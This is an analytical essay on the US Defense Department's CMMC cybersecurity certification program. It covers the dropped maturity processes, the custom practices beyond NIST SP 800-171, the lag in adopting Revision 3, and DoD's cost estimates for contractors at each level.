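These doubts would matter less if companies with high maturity scores turned out to have fewer breaches. DoD could then use the scores without knowing exactly why they worked, much as an insurer can charge young drivers more without knowing exactly why they have more accidents.

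Carnegie Mellon University and Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory defended process maturity in the appendices by citing "decades of research" through the application of earlier maturity models. The appendices name those models but give no results about breaches. Even strong results from software engineering would not show whether mature processes improve security. A software company can count its defects to see whether a new way of working reduces them, but a defense contractor may never find out that someone copied its drawings. Attackers also change their methods when the old ones stop working.

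DoD adopted and later dropped the maturity processes without knowing whether they prevented breaches. CMMC itself produced no data on this. GAO found in late 2021 that the only organizations assessed were those seeking to become assessors.

A good study would be difficult. It would have to compare companies with the same practices but different maturity scores, because otherwise the practices could explain the result. Mature companies also tend to be larger, which gives them more money for security but makes them more attractive targets. They may also report more breaches because they notice more of them.

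DoD could have avoided most of these problems by studying whether companies kept up their practices, which is easier to observe and does not require a breach. It could have certified a group of companies, returned without warning after 18 months, and checked which practices each company still had in place. If the companies with better plans and procedures had kept up more of their practices, that would have been direct evidence for the claim about stress.

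The available figures cover only whether companies met the security requirements. DoD's own specialists assessed 110 companies against the NIST standard in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, and officials told GAO that only about 16 percent showed they met every requirement. With later assessments included, the figure had risen to about 22 percent by October 2021. Most of these companies had not yet put all the practices in place, so it was early to ask how well established those practices were.

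A supporter of maturity processes could use the same figures to argue that companies still had gaps years after the deadline for the NIST standard perhaps because nobody had the job, the money or a due date for closing them. A Level 3 plan was supposed to fix that. I expect this is partly true of large companies, where it can be unclear which department is responsible.

### What DoD dropped and what remained

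DoD removed the maturity processes without arguing that they were useless. According to 256 Today's *DOD simplifies process for defense contractors to comply with cybersecurity rules*, a DoD official said the original program had looked at whether companies' ways of achieving compliance were repeatable. The department then decided to stop assessing "that process piece" and assess only the cybersecurity requirements. This explanation gives little reason for the change, although the change fits DoD's general aim of simplifying the scheme.

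Glenda Snodgrass, a consultant who helps companies comply, called the removal of the processes "HUGE" in The Net Effect's same-day newsletter, *Announcing CMMC 2.0 and The Way Forward* (2021). She considered it a win for small contractors, who would have much less to document and so less to pay for, but thought that eliminating Levels 2 and 4 changed almost nothing. Her view of the processes is somewhat more credible because she could have earned money from the extra paperwork.

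She also warned that plenty of documentation remained. NIST SP 800-171 still required a system security plan, and by her estimate nearly half of the standard's requirements called for documentation. One is to define, document, approve and enforce restrictions on who can change a system. Assessors could also still ask for a company's policies and procedures as evidence that a practice was in place.

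Under CMMC 2.0, the machine shop with the incomplete plan would no longer fail for lack of a budget and due dates. It would still have to describe its incident response in the system security plan and show that the response worked. DoD mainly gave up the check on whether managers had committed money and people to security, along with the reviews and standardization at the top two levels.

NIST later put part of this back. Revision 3 of SP 800-171, published in May 2024, requires organizations to develop and document the policies and procedures they need to protect CUI, distribute them to the right people, and review them periodically. This is very close to the two processes at old Level 2, but as one requirement instead of 34. Revision 3 has no equivalent of the funded plan for each domain. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that DoD still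 holds contractors to Revision 2, so Revision 3 hasn't changed what they must do for DoD.

Snodgrass expected process maturity to return in a later version of CMMC, but the original requirements probably won't. When the Department of War suspended the next phase of the rollout in July 2026, it said it wanted to replace "bureaucratic compliance" with resilient security measures. An original requirement such as a mission statement for access control is hard to justify under that goal.

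But in September 2026, DoD's Chief Information Officer, Kirsten Davies, complained that compliance was only a "point-in-time check" and said that security had to be continuous, according to Harper. The maturity processes in CMMC 1.0 were meant to address the same concern about what happens after the assessor leaves, by certifying a company's policies and plans. Continuous checks could instead cover the practices themselves, for instance by confirming every month that the accounts of former employees are closed.

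That would be much better evidence of a habit, as long as someone outside the company sees the results. For now, though, DoD is cutting back on outside checks. MeriTalk reports that a memo of 3 September 2026 directed contracting officers to remove third-party assessment requirements from active solicitations and existing contracts.

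## Custom practices and the return to NIST standards

Even without the maturity processes, old Level 3 would have required more than contractors already had to do, because it added 20 practices to the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171. Many of the added practices took more work than writing a missing policy, because a company had to buy services, configure equipment, or test its backups by restoring files.

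### Where the 171 practices came from

The Department of Defense gave the sources of the practices in the model itself:

| Level | NIST SP 800-171 | Draft NIST SP 800-171B | Other sources | New practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| 2 | 48 | 0 | 7 | 55 |
| 3 | 45 | 0 | 13 | 58 |
| 4 | 0 | 11 | 15 | 26 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Total | 110 | 15 | 46 | 171 |

When DoD wrote CMMC 1.0, it had only a draft of NIST's supplement on advanced attackers, called 800-171B. NIST finished the supplement in February 2021 and renamed it SP 800-172.

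The interim rule counts 61 "CMMC practices" beyond the 110, while the table shows only 46 from other sources. The rule's count also includes the 15 draft requirements. DoD probably grouped these with the other 46 because no contract clause required any of the 61.

By coincidence, a Level 4 company also had 46 practices beyond SP 800-171: 20 from the lower levels and 26 new at Level 4. Only 35 of these were custom, because the other 11 came from NIST's draft.

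Some of these measures, including tested backups, filtering of web addresses and isolated testing of email attachments, were already on a widely used list of security controls from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit. DoD selected such measures and made them a condition of winning a contract.

### What the 20 extra practices would have stopped

Suppose an attacker wants the drawings held by the machine shop from the earlier sections. The attacker sends the shop an email that appears to come from its customer, a large defense contractor, with an attached file called "revised drawing".

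Old Level 3 had several practices that could have interrupted this attack. Protection against email forgery checks whether the message came from a server the customer uses. Sandboxing opens a suspicious attachment in an isolated environment and monitors its behavior, which can catch malicious code that ordinary antivirus software doesn't recognize.

If an employee opens the file anyway, the malicious program will often try to contact the attacker's server. To find it, the program looks up the server's name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. A DNS filter blocks lookups of names known to be malicious, so the program can't receive instructions from that address or send the drawings to it. The filter can also stop a fake login page from loading when an employee clicks on a link to it.

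None of these measures is certain to work, but an attacker has to get past all of them. An attacker can take over the customer's real email account, delay the malicious behavior until the attachment has left the sandbox, or use a new address that isn't on any blocklist.

The full set covered much more than email:

| Subject | Added at Level 2 | Added at Level 3 | Attack or failure addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
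| Email | | Spam filtering, forgery protection, sandboxing | Phishing and malicious attachments |
| Network | Encrypted sessions for managing network devices | DNS filtering | Stolen administrator passwords, contact with attackers' servers |
| Backups | Regular, tested backups | Complete and resilient backups | Ransomware, equipment failure |
| Logs | Reviewing logs | Collecting logs in a central place | Intruders who go unnoticed or erase their tracks |
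| Incidents | Detecting events, sorting them, responding by set procedures, finding root causes | | Slow responses, repeated intrusions |
| Risk | | Ranking risks, planning how to reduce them, managing unsupported products separately | Known weaknesses that nobody fixes |
| Information and software | | Procedures for CUI, a policy against posting it publicly, checks on in-house software, outside threat intelligence | Accidental disclosure, flaws in the company's own code, attacks already seen elsewhere |

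The practice on unsupported products would have mattered a lot to a machine shop. A milling machine can last for decades, and the computer that controls it may run an operating system that its maker stopped updating years ago, leaving flaws that attackers know about. Replacing the machine could be ruinously expensive, so CMMC 1.0 let a company keep such products if it managed them separately and restricted them as necessary. For example, the shop could disconnect the machine's computer from the internet and the office network.

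Testing backups matters because companies often discover that a backup is incomplete only when they need it. In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a company's files, along with any backups they can find, and demand payment for the key. A company that keeps a copy out of their reach and has practiced restoring it can get back to work without paying.

### Did the NIST standard have gaps?

The usual argument for a custom list is that NIST wrote SP 800-171 to keep CUI confidential, but companies also need their data to be accurate and available. For example, SP 800-171 requires a company to protect the confidentiality of any CUI in its backups, but doesn't require it to make backups.

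The argument that SP 800-171 was concerned only with confidentiality supports adding the backup practices, but not most of the others. DNS filtering, sandboxing and protection against forged email all help keep information secret. If SP 800-171 should have required them, then NIST left out useful protections for confidentiality.

The availability argument also fits awkwardly with CMMC's main purpose, which was to stop the theft of information, because a backup can't undo a theft. Backups do keep a supplier in business after an attack, and DoD has good reason to care about that, but a supplier with no CUI can also hold up missile production. If DoD wanted to protect production, it should have required backups from important suppliers whether or not they held CUI.

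Some of the 20 practices also overlapped with requirements in SP 800-171. That standard already required a company to be able to prepare for, detect, analyze, contain and recover from incidents. CMMC 1.0 had separate practices for detecting, sorting and responding to events, which mostly spelled out the same duty. It also required periodic risk assessments twice, once in NIST's words and once in more detail.

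Still, there were real gaps. For instance, SP 800-171 requires protection from malicious code "at appropriate locations". A company might include a DNS filter or a sandbox in that protection, or it might install only ordinary antivirus software.

TrustedSec, a security consultancy, called the loss of the extra practices "unfortunate" because many of them covered important topics that SP 800-171 didn't address. But it thought the change made CMMC simpler, since NIST had generally explained the intent of its requirements better than DoD had explained its own. It suggested the extra practices could go into the next edition of SP 800-171.

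### Why one list was better than two

TrustedSec's suggestion would have kept the useful practices without a separate DoD list, which had several disadvantages even if every practice on it was sensible.

Two sets of rules applied to the same data. Suppose a machine shop met all 110 NIST requirements but had no DNS filter. It would have complied with the safeguards in the CUI clause, so it could have received drawings under an ordinary contract. Under a contract that required old Level 3, it would have failed its assessment and couldn't have received the same drawings. DoD would have required the filter in some contracts but not others throughout its planned five-year phase-in of CMMC.

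A custom list also makes it harder to recognize assessments that a company has already passed. According to *DoD Issues Final Rule Establishing CMMC Program*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, some contractors could get a certificate for the new Level 2 without another assessment. Before the final CMMC rule took effect, they needed to have earned a perfect score, with no unfinished plans of action, in an in-depth assessment by DoD's own specialists. The certificate would last three years from the date of that assessment.

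DoD could offer this because both assessments covered the same 110 requirements. Under CMMC 1.0, the earlier assessment would have left the 20 extra practices unchecked. But the benefit was modest. DoD reported in its final rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), that its specialists had assessed only 357 entities, and many of those probably fell short of a perfect score.

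DoD would also have had to update the list as attackers changed their methods. That would have meant deciding when a practice was out of date, writing guidance for its replacement and retraining the assessors. NIST has staff who do this work for the whole federal government, so DoD would have been duplicating it for 46 practices while also running the certification program.

These are good reasons to keep a custom list out of a certificate, but dropping the requirement meant fewer companies would adopt the practices. DoD offers some of the same protection for free. GAO reported in March 2026 that the National Security Agency (NSA) provides defense contractors with a service that blocks connections to malicious or suspicious domains. The service had more than 1,000 participants in August 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Say Hello to 2.0* (2021), another law firm's summary, puts the number of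 companies that handle CUI at about 80,000. The free service has reached only a small fraction of the companies that old Level 3 would have required to have a filter, though some of the others surely buy one elsewhere.

### What replaced the custom practices

With the custom practices gone, the new Level 2 was identical to NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Model Overview* (2021) lists 14 domains, matching NIST's subject areas, instead of the 17 in CMMC 1.0. Asset management, recovery and situational awareness were no longer separate domains. Of the four recovery practices, only the NIST requirement to keep backups confidential survived, and it moved to media protection.

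DoD also started using NIST's numbers. The practice on failed login attempts had been AC.2.009, a label used only in CMMC. It became AC.L2-3.1.8, where 3.1.8 is the requirement's number in SP 800-171. A company that already had a system security plan organized by NIST's numbers could now use it for CMMC without a conversion table.

DoD took longer to settle the requirements for the highest level. In its December 2021 overview, it listed the Level 3 practices as "TBD". It had therefore discarded the custom practices of old Levels 4 and 5 before deciding what would replace them. Two years later, in the proposed rule *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2023), DoD chose 24 of the 35 requirements in SP 800-172 for Level 3.

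A company at new Level 3 must therefore meet 134 requirements, compared with 171 practices at old Level 5. Among the 24 additions, it must:

- run a security operations center around the clock, although some staff can work remotely or be on call
- search its own systems for intruders that its other defenses have missed
- carry out penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, at least once a year

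NIST leaves some values in these requirements blank for each organization to set, and DoD has filled them in. For example, NIST doesn't specify how quickly a company must be able to deploy its incident response team, so DoD set a limit of 24 hours, as it had at the old Level 5. DoD still adapts the requirements to its needs, but within limits that NIST has set.

### How DoD chose the 24

In its overview of the proposed rule, DoD calls the 24 requirements "selected" but doesn't say how it selected them. Its choices suggest two criteria.

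DoD seems to have started from the requirements it had used before. Most of the 15 draft requirements in CMMC 1.0 reappear among the 24, including the security operations center from old Level 4 and the incident response team from old Level 5. Drawing from both levels is also consistent with their merger into one.

It also seems to have avoided requirements that would be hard to carry out or assess. The 11 it left out include misleading attackers with false information, using varied components so that one flaw doesn't affect them all, and moving systems and data around so that attackers can't rely on what they have learned. These measures make sense against a patient state attacker, but it would be hard for an assessor to judge whether a company had misled its attackers enough. Moving systems around could also cause more outages than it prevented.

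But difficulty can't explain every omission. DoD also left out automated tools for managing passwords, which are common, and the ongoing monitoring of people and systems for suspicious behavior, which it had required at old Level 5. It may have thought the monitoring in SP 800-171 was enough. That would be questionable for its most sensitive programs, because unusual behavior may be the only sign of a skilled attacker who has stolen an employee's password.

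### Stuck on Revision 2

Using a NIST standard saves DoD the work of writing its own, but it also means that NIST decides when the standard changes. DoD proposed its CMMC rule in December 2023, based on Revision 2 of SP 800-171. NIST published Revision 3 on 14 May 2024, but DoD kept Revision 2 in the final rule, which it published on 15 October 2024. The rule took effect that December, seven months after Revision 3 replaced Revision 2.

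The CUI clause normally requires contractors to follow whichever edition of SP 800-171 is in force when DoD invites offers, so Revision 3 would have applied to new contracts as soon as NIST published it. On 2 May 2024, twelve days before publication, DoD issued an exception that kept contractors on Revision 2.

The CMMC rule, by contrast, incorporates Revision 2 by reference, which makes that specific edition part of the regulation. DoD has to amend the rule to adopt a newer one. It could perhaps have switched to Revision 3 before it finished the rule, but the public had commented on a proposal based on Revision 2. A switch would probably have required another round of comments, three years after DoD had announced CMMC 2.0.

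In Revision 3, NIST removed or combined several of Revision 2's requirements, introduced new ones, and added many more blanks for organizations to fill in, according to *NIST SP 800-171 R3*, an overview by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The number of requirements fell from 110 to 97, but that doesn't make the standard less demanding, since a combined requirement can involve as much work as the ones it replaced.

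NIST also did part of what TrustedSec had hoped for. Revision 3 requires companies to replace unsupported products or find another way to reduce the risk, and to have a plan for supply chain risks, as the old Level 4 did. It still doesn't specifically require DNS filtering, email sandboxing or tested backups.

In April 2025, DoD published the values it wants contractors to use for the blanks in Revision 3. A vendor's guide, *NIST 800-171 Rev 3*, describes this as a clear sign that DoD is preparing to switch to that revision. That seems right, but publishing the values didn't change what contractors have to do.

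By March 2026, DoD still hadn't updated CMMC. GAO listed changing standards among the outside factors that could keep the program from meeting its goals, along with a shortage of assessors and the risk that companies would leave defense work. Officials from the bodies that oversee and train assessors told GAO they could need up to a year to update courses and exams after DoD finished the new rules and guidance.

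DoD officials said they had not assessed such factors because they were outside the department's control. That is a weak excuse for Revision 3. NIST sets its own publication schedule, but it had released drafts for comment long before the final version, and DoD controls when it begins to amend its own rule. The officials also said they could manage the risks by waiving assessments. A waiver would let a contract go ahead, but it would not move the program to the current standard. GAO recommended that DoD document these factors and plan for them, and DoD agreed.

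CMMC 1.0 had the same problem despite its custom practices. DoD based the model of 30 January 2020 on Revision 1 of SP 800-171, and NIST released Revision 2 the next month. This had little effect because Revision 2 did not change the substance of the 110 requirements. But if CMMC 1.0 had still been in use in 2024, DoD would have had to adapt to Revision 3 and also check which of its 46 custom practices repeated or contradicted it.

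DoD could make it easier to borrow NIST's standards by setting a regular timetable. For example, it could commit to proposing an amendment within six months of each new edition and give companies two years to adapt. DoD would still be behind NIST, but by a predictable amount, so contractors would know how long their current work would remain valid.

SC Media reported in September 2026 that DoD is staying with Revision 2 while its task force reviews the program. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026) told small businesses that the task force would use their comments to "definitively reduce compliance and cost burdens". A quick move to Revision 3 would add to those burdens, at least at first, because companies would have to revise their security plans and some of their safeguards. But while DoD waits, companies still working towards the 110 requirements are building their systems around an edition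 that NIST has already replaced.

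## The cost objections and what drove the cost

Companies objected to the cost of CMMC 1.0 from the start, and even DoD's own estimates were high for the firms that handled CUI. In the interim rule, the Department of Defense estimated what each level would cost a small firm per year:

| Level | Setup, averaged over 20 years | Yearly upkeep | Assessment, averaged over 3 years | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
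| 1 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $407 | $20,154 | $7,489 | $28,050 |
| 3 | $1,311 | $41,666 | $17,032 | $60,009 |
| 4 | $46,917 | $301,514 | $23,355 | $371,786 |
| 5 | $61,511 | $384,666 | $36,697 | $482,874 |

Setup means the hardware, software and labor a firm needs to meet a level's new requirements for the first time. Upkeep means recurring fees and the labor needed to keep the technology current. The assessment column includes the firm's staff time as well as the assessor's time and travel.

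The first year would have cost more than the yearly averages suggest. A small firm going for Level 3 would have paid $26,214 for setup, $41,666 for upkeep and $51,096 for the assessment that year. The total, about $119,000, was twice the yearly average, and the firm would have had to spend most of it before winning the contract. At Level 4, the first-year total would have been about $1.3 million.

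DoD also compared the average yearly costs with firms' revenue. Level 3 would cost 1.2 percent of revenue for an engineering firm with revenue of $5 million, and less than 0.4 percent for one with $16.5 million, the most an engineering firm could earn and still count as small. One commenter objected that starting at $5 million left out many small businesses. A shop with revenue of $1 million would spend 6 percent of it on Level 3 in an average year and 12 percent in the first year, unless its network was simple enough to lower the cost.

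The estimate depends heavily on DoD's assumption that contractors "should have already implemented" the 15 basic safeguards and the 110 NIST requirements under earlier contracts. DoD therefore left out the cost of implementing them. As a result, Level 1 has no setup or upkeep cost, and the setup and upkeep figures for Level 3 cover only 23 requirements (the 20 custom practices and three maturity processes).

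### $6.5 billion a year

DoD estimated that the interim rule would cost about $6.5 billion a year in 2016 dollars, counting companies of all sizes. This was roughly 1.5 percent of the $420 billion that DoD committed to contracts in fiscal year 2020. Companies would bear almost all of the cost. DoD expected its own net cost to be about $300,000 a year, because avoiding duplicate assessments would save it nearly as much as it spent on the new ones.

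The Department of Defense would probably have paid much of the companies' share too, through higher prices. In its 2023 proposed rule, it said it had no plans to reimburse companies separately and that they could recover the cost through their prices. If every bidder needs a certificate, prices should rise to cover it. But a certificate costs about the same whether a firm has one defense contract or fifty. A machine shop that gets a tenth of its income from defense has less defense work to spread the cost over than a competitor that does only defense work, so it may have to absorb the loss or stop bidding.

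It is hard to tell whether CMMC was worth $6.5 billion a year, because the Department of Defense (DoD) didn't estimate how much of the loss from malicious cyber activity it would prevent. DoD cited a Council of Economic Advisers estimate that such activity cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. To pay for itself on that measure alone, CMMC would have had to prevent about 6 to 11 percent of the national loss, which seems like a lot for a scheme that covered only defense contractors. The measure may be unfair to CMMC, since the theft of a weapon design can do military harm that doesn't appear in economic figures, but DoD didn't put a value on that harm either.

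### What the commenters said

Counts of the public comments on the interim rule range from 189 to more than 850, mostly because people counted different things. GAO reports that DoD received 189 comments between September and November 2020. Some were many pages long and covered several topics, and the CMMC program counted more than 800 separate items in them. The figure of more than 850 is probably a later count of the same items. DoD later counted about 750 comments on CMMC itself. The remaining items were probably about the scoring system for the NIST standard, which the interim rule also introduced.

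Many commenters said DoD's cost estimates were too low. According to DoD's summary, they thought it had left out the cost of fixing unmet requirements, the management time a small company would need to develop mature processes, and the costs of foreign suppliers. Others said that requiring the same measures of every company would take a larger share of a small firm's budget, and that small firms had few ways to recover the money. Some commenters warned that universities might have to turn down DoD research funds because even Level 1 would be too burdensome.

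The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, which had asked DoD in 2019 to cut the model down, raised similar concerns about the interim rule. The CMMC program office met with the Office of Advocacy in July 2022 to go over the changes DoD had planned in response.

Small contractors also told GAO that they had trouble getting the answers they needed to prepare for an assessment and estimate its cost. DoD had promised guidance on which systems and equipment an assessment would cover, but hadn't published it by October 2021. People who had trained as assessors said the guidance would greatly affect the price. One participant in GAO's discussion with small contractors said that small businesses might see the added cost and uncertainty as reasons to leave government contracting.

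DoD had estimated that an in-depth assessment by its own specialists would take 420 hours of a company's staff time. Representatives of one company that had gone through such an assessment told GAO that it took 3,600 hours. At the average hourly rate in DoD's estimate, about $121, that would raise the cost from about $51,000 to $434,000.

This is only one company, and GAO doesn't give its size or say what the staff did with the time. If they spent some of it fixing security gaps, that time wasn't really part of the assessment. A large company with several networks would also need more time than a small one. So the figure doesn't show that DoD's estimates were generally off by a factor of nine.

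But there are other signs that they were too low. The 420 hours were for a government assessment of the NIST requirements alone. For an assessment at old Level 3, which covered more, the Department of Defense assumed that a small firm's staff would need only 192 hours. The department called the 420 hours an upper estimate that assumed a large IT workforce of 20 people. Even so, it's hard to see how a small firm could get through the longer list of requirements in less than half the time.

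### DoD's reply, and the cost it left out

DoD answered many of these complaints the same way, saying that companies were counting the cost of rules they had already agreed to follow. In 2023, it pointed out that the deadline for the NIST requirements had passed at the end of 2017. It added that its information doesn't become less valuable when it moves to a small contractor.

This is mostly right as a point about fairness. A company that was paid for a contract with the CUI clause but never set up multifactor authentication can't reasonably blame CMMC for the cost. It may also have underbid competitors that had done the work and included the cost in their prices.

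But DoD had good evidence that its assumption was a bad guide to what companies would have to spend. In the interim rule, it reported that only 36 percent of the contractors its specialists had assessed in depth met all 110 requirements. (Officials later gave GAO a figure of about 16 percent.) It also cited surveys by two trade groups. In a 2017 Aerospace Industries Association survey, contractors reported implementation rates of only 38 to 54 percent for at least ten of the requirements. In a 2018 National Defense Industrial Association survey, 36 percent of respondents didn't know about the CUI clause and 45 percent hadn't read the NIST standard.

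DoD acknowledged that the surveys were small. It still used them to argue that it needed CMMC because companies hadn't met the requirements, and then estimated CMMC's cost on the assumption that companies had met them.

An agency that estimates the cost of a new rule usually counts only what the rule adds, and the NIST requirements weren't new. But the older rules had let companies put off requirements they hadn't met, while CMMC 1.0 would have made them pay for all the missing safeguards before their next contract that required Level 3. For a small firm, the timing of a large bill can matter as much as its size. DoD's reply also doesn't apply to companies that are new to defense work and never agreed to the earlier rules.

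DoD never estimated the missing cost, saying only that it would vary widely with a company's size and the complexity of its systems. DoD's figures for the 23 extra requirements at old Level 3 give a rough sense of the scale, working out to about $1,900 a year per requirement. If a small firm still had to meet 23 of the 110 NIST requirements, and these cost the same on average, its yearly cost at Level 3 would rise from about $60,000 to $103,000.

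DoD's reply was weakest on the custom practices and maturity processes, because no contractor had agreed to those before CMMC and DoD itself counted them as new costs in its estimate.

### Which part of CMMC 1.0 was expensive?

Setting up and maintaining the custom practices and maturity processes accounted for $42,977 of the $60,009 annual cost of the old Level 3, or 72 percent. The assessment accounted for the other 28 percent.

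DoD gave a single figure for all 23 requirements, so there is no way to tell how much of the $42,977 was for practices and how much for processes. The practices probably cost more, since several, such as DNS filtering and central log collection, usually involve a subscription or a service contract. But DoD may have underestimated the cost of the processes, because it counted only three of them and an assessor would have checked 51.

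The rule doesn't give each level's share of the yearly cost, but it's easy to work out by multiplying DoD's cost per firm by the number of small firms it expected at each level:

| Level | Small firms | Cost per firm per year | Cost for all small firms per year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97,992 | $1,000 | $98 million | 3% |
| 2 | 16,334 | $28,050 | $458 million | 13% |
| 3 | 48,999 | $60,009 | $2,940 million | 83% |
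| 4 | 33 | $371,786 | $12 million | 0.3% |
| 5 | 33 | $482,874 | $16 million | 0.5% |
| Total | 163,391 | | $3,525 million | 100% |

Levels 4 and 5 would have been very expensive for the firms that needed them. Setup and upkeep at Level 4 would have cost eight times as much as at Level 3. Level 5 would have cost a firm with revenue of $6.5 million more than 7 percent of that revenue every year. But DoD expected only 66 small firms across the two levels, so these levels added little to the total cost.

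These shares are only as reliable as DoD's projections, which seem to have come from a simple formula. But the conclusion about Level 3 doesn't depend much on the projections. If only half as many firms had needed Level 3 and the rest had stayed at Level 1, Level 3 would still account for about 70 percent of the total.

The same figures can show roughly what each of the changes in CMMC 2.0 would have saved if DoD had made it alone:

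| Change | Effect on small firms' total yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Abolish Level 2, and its firms stay at Level 1 | Falls by $442 million (13%) |
| Abolish Level 2, and its firms go to Level 3 | Rises by $522 million (15%) |
| Abolish Level 4, and its firms go to Level 5 | Rises by $4 million (0.1%) |
| Let Level 1 firms assess themselves for free | Falls by $98 million (3%) |
| Remove custom practices and maturity processes from Level 3 | Falls by $2,106 million (60%) |

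Abolishing two levels might have saved or cost money, depending on which levels the firms moved to. Any saving at Level 2 would have been a little artificial, because no contract was expected to require that level and firms could have avoided the cost by not applying. The large saving came from removing requirements at Level 3, which DoD could have done while keeping all five levels.

In its 2020 interim rule, the Department of Defense considered removing some or all of the 20 custom practices from Level 3, or moving them up to Level 4. It decided against this because most companies with CUI would never reach Level 4, so the gaps the practices were meant to fill would stay open. The step from Level 3 to Level 4 would also become "more abrupt".

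The first reason is serious, because some of the practices filled real gaps in the NIST standard. The second is much weaker. A company with ordinary CUI would have had no reason to seek Level 4, so it would have gained nothing from an easier transition to that level. Yet DoD wanted tens of thousands of small firms to pay for extra practices at Level 3 partly to make the levels progress evenly.

The number of levels therefore affected the cost indirectly. Having five levels didn't cost much in itself, but it gave DoD a reason to put more requirements into the level that most companies with CUI would need. With fewer levels, each tied to an existing standard, DoD would have had less reason to worry about the size of the steps between them.

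The Department of Defense reports that a few commenters suggested using only the NIST standard for Levels 1 to 3 and adding further requirements only at Levels 4 and 5. That would have removed most of the cost without changing the number of levels.

### What DoD wanted from its review

In its 2024 final rule, the Department of Defense lists five goals for its 2021 internal review:

- safeguard sensitive information to protect the armed forces
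- enforce cybersecurity standards that keep up with changing threats
- hold companies accountable while minimizing barriers to compliance
- maintain a collaborative culture of cybersecurity
- keep the public's trust through high professional and ethical standards

Cost appears only indirectly, as one of the barriers to compliance, and none of the goals concerns the number of levels. Elsewhere in the rule, DoD says directly that the review focused on reducing costs for small businesses and aligning the requirements with other federal standards.

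DoD's account is believable, though it was written three years after the review, when DoD had good reason to stress how much it had done for small businesses. The team's original instructions included looking at the barriers to certification, and removing the custom practices and maturity processes served both aims that DoD describes. Abolishing Levels 2 and 4 made the scheme simpler, but it's hard to justify as a way of saving money.

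### Why the estimate for an assessment doubled

If CMMC 2.0 was simpler, its assessments should have been cheaper. Yet when the Department of Defense published new estimates in 2023, its figure for a small firm's outside assessment had roughly doubled:

| Small firm's cost | CMMC 1.0 (2020 estimate) | CMMC 2.0 (2023 estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| One Level 1 assessment | $3,000, by an outside assessor every three years | $5,977, by the firm itself every year |
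| One outside assessment for CUI | $51,096 | $101,752 |
| Assessor's part of that | $28,616 | $31,234 |
| Firm's part of that | $22,479 | $70,518 |
| Custom practices and maturity processes for CUI, per year | $42,977 | $0 |
| Total for CUI with an outside assessment, per year | $60,009 | $34,890 |

The assessor's part of the cost rose by only 9 percent. Almost all of the increase came from the firm's own projected spending, which more than tripled.

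DoD said it had made its new estimates more realistic because commenters had called the earlier ones too low. It now assumed that a small firm would pay an outside IT provider to help it prepare for and take part in the assessment. It also allowed more time for preparation, added a review by a senior manager, and used higher hourly rates that included more of the cost of employing someone. The outside IT provider, at $260 an hour, accounts for about $46,000 of the new figure.

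The assessor's part stayed almost the same because DoD assumed fewer hours but a higher hourly rate. In 2020, it assumed a team of four would work 228 hours in total, at the same hourly rates as the contractor's own employees, which left little room for an assessment company's overhead and profit. In 2023, it assumed a team of three would work 120 hours, at more than twice the rate. DoD doesn't say why it cut the hours, but the shorter list of requirements may be part of the reason.

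An assessment under CMMC 1.0 would probably have cost at least as much as the 2023 figure, and DoD had underestimated it. The new estimate therefore doesn't mean that simplifying CMMC made assessments more expensive. Inflation explains some of the rise, but not nearly enough to account for a doubling.

The change is even larger for self-assessments against the NIST standard. In 2020, DoD estimated that a company could calculate and submit its score in 45 minutes, at a cost of about $74. A commenter objected that companies would also have to review documents and check their results. In 2023, DoD estimated that a self-assessment at the new Level 2 would cost a small firm $34,277. The two figures cover different amounts of work, since in 2020 DoD assumed that the company already knew which requirements it met. The commenter was right to object, because finding that out is most of the work.

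Although the estimates for assessments are higher, the estimated total for a small firm with CUI is lower under CMMC 2.0. An outside assessment costs $104,670 over three years, or about $34,900 a year, including the yearly statements in which a senior official confirms that the firm still complies. That is 42 percent less than the old estimate for Level 3. A firm that can assess itself pays about $12,400 a year, or 79 percent less.

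The real saving is probably larger, because the old total included an unrealistically low assessment cost. With the 2023 assessment figure, old Level 3 would cost about $78,000 a year, and dropping the custom practices and maturity processes would cut that by more than half.

DoD's estimate of the yearly cost for Level 1 firms rose from $1,000 to $5,977, even though they no longer have to hire an assessor. Part of the increase comes from firms assessing themselves every year instead of paying for an assessment every three years. Most of the rest comes from the new assumptions about outside help and managers' time. The estimates don't show whether the change saved these firms money or left them worse off.

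### Larger companies and the new Level 3

For larger companies, DoD's 2023 estimates ranged from $4,042 for a yearly self-assessment at Level 1 to $117,768 for an outside assessment at the new Level 2, including three years of statements. The Level 2 estimate is only 13 percent higher than the one for a small firm. This supports the commenters who said CMMC weighs more heavily on small firms, because a company with a hundred times the revenue would pay almost the same for its certificate. At Level 1, a small firm would pay more than a large one, since DoD assumes small firms have to buy outside help.

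That range leaves out the most expensive part of CMMC 2.0, which is meeting the 24 additional requirements from SP 800-172 before an assessment at the new Level 3. DoD expected this to cost a larger company $21.1 million for setup and another $4.12 million a year for upkeep. DoD estimated that the Level 3 assessment itself would cost such a company $44,445 over three years. The company would also need an outside assessment at the new Level 2 before the government would assess it for Level 3.

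The highest level is still expensive even after DoD dropped the custom practices, because protecting against a skilled state attacker costs a lot whoever writes the requirements. DoD expects only a small number of companies to need that level, which limits the total cost.

DoD's cost estimates also depend heavily on what it chooses to count. It attributes $21.1 million in setup costs to 24 requirements at Level 3 and nothing to the 110 requirements at the new Level 2, because only the 24 are new requirements.

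### What companies actually pay

DoD leaves assessors' prices to the market, so they depend on how many assessors are available as well as on the size of the network. There seems to be no reliable survey of what companies paid in 2025 and 2026, and articles about the cost of CMMC often just repeat DoD's estimates. For example, Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025), a law firm's guide, gives $40,691 as the cost of a larger company's self-assessment at the new Level 2, which is DoD's 2023 figure without the cost of the official's statement of compliance.

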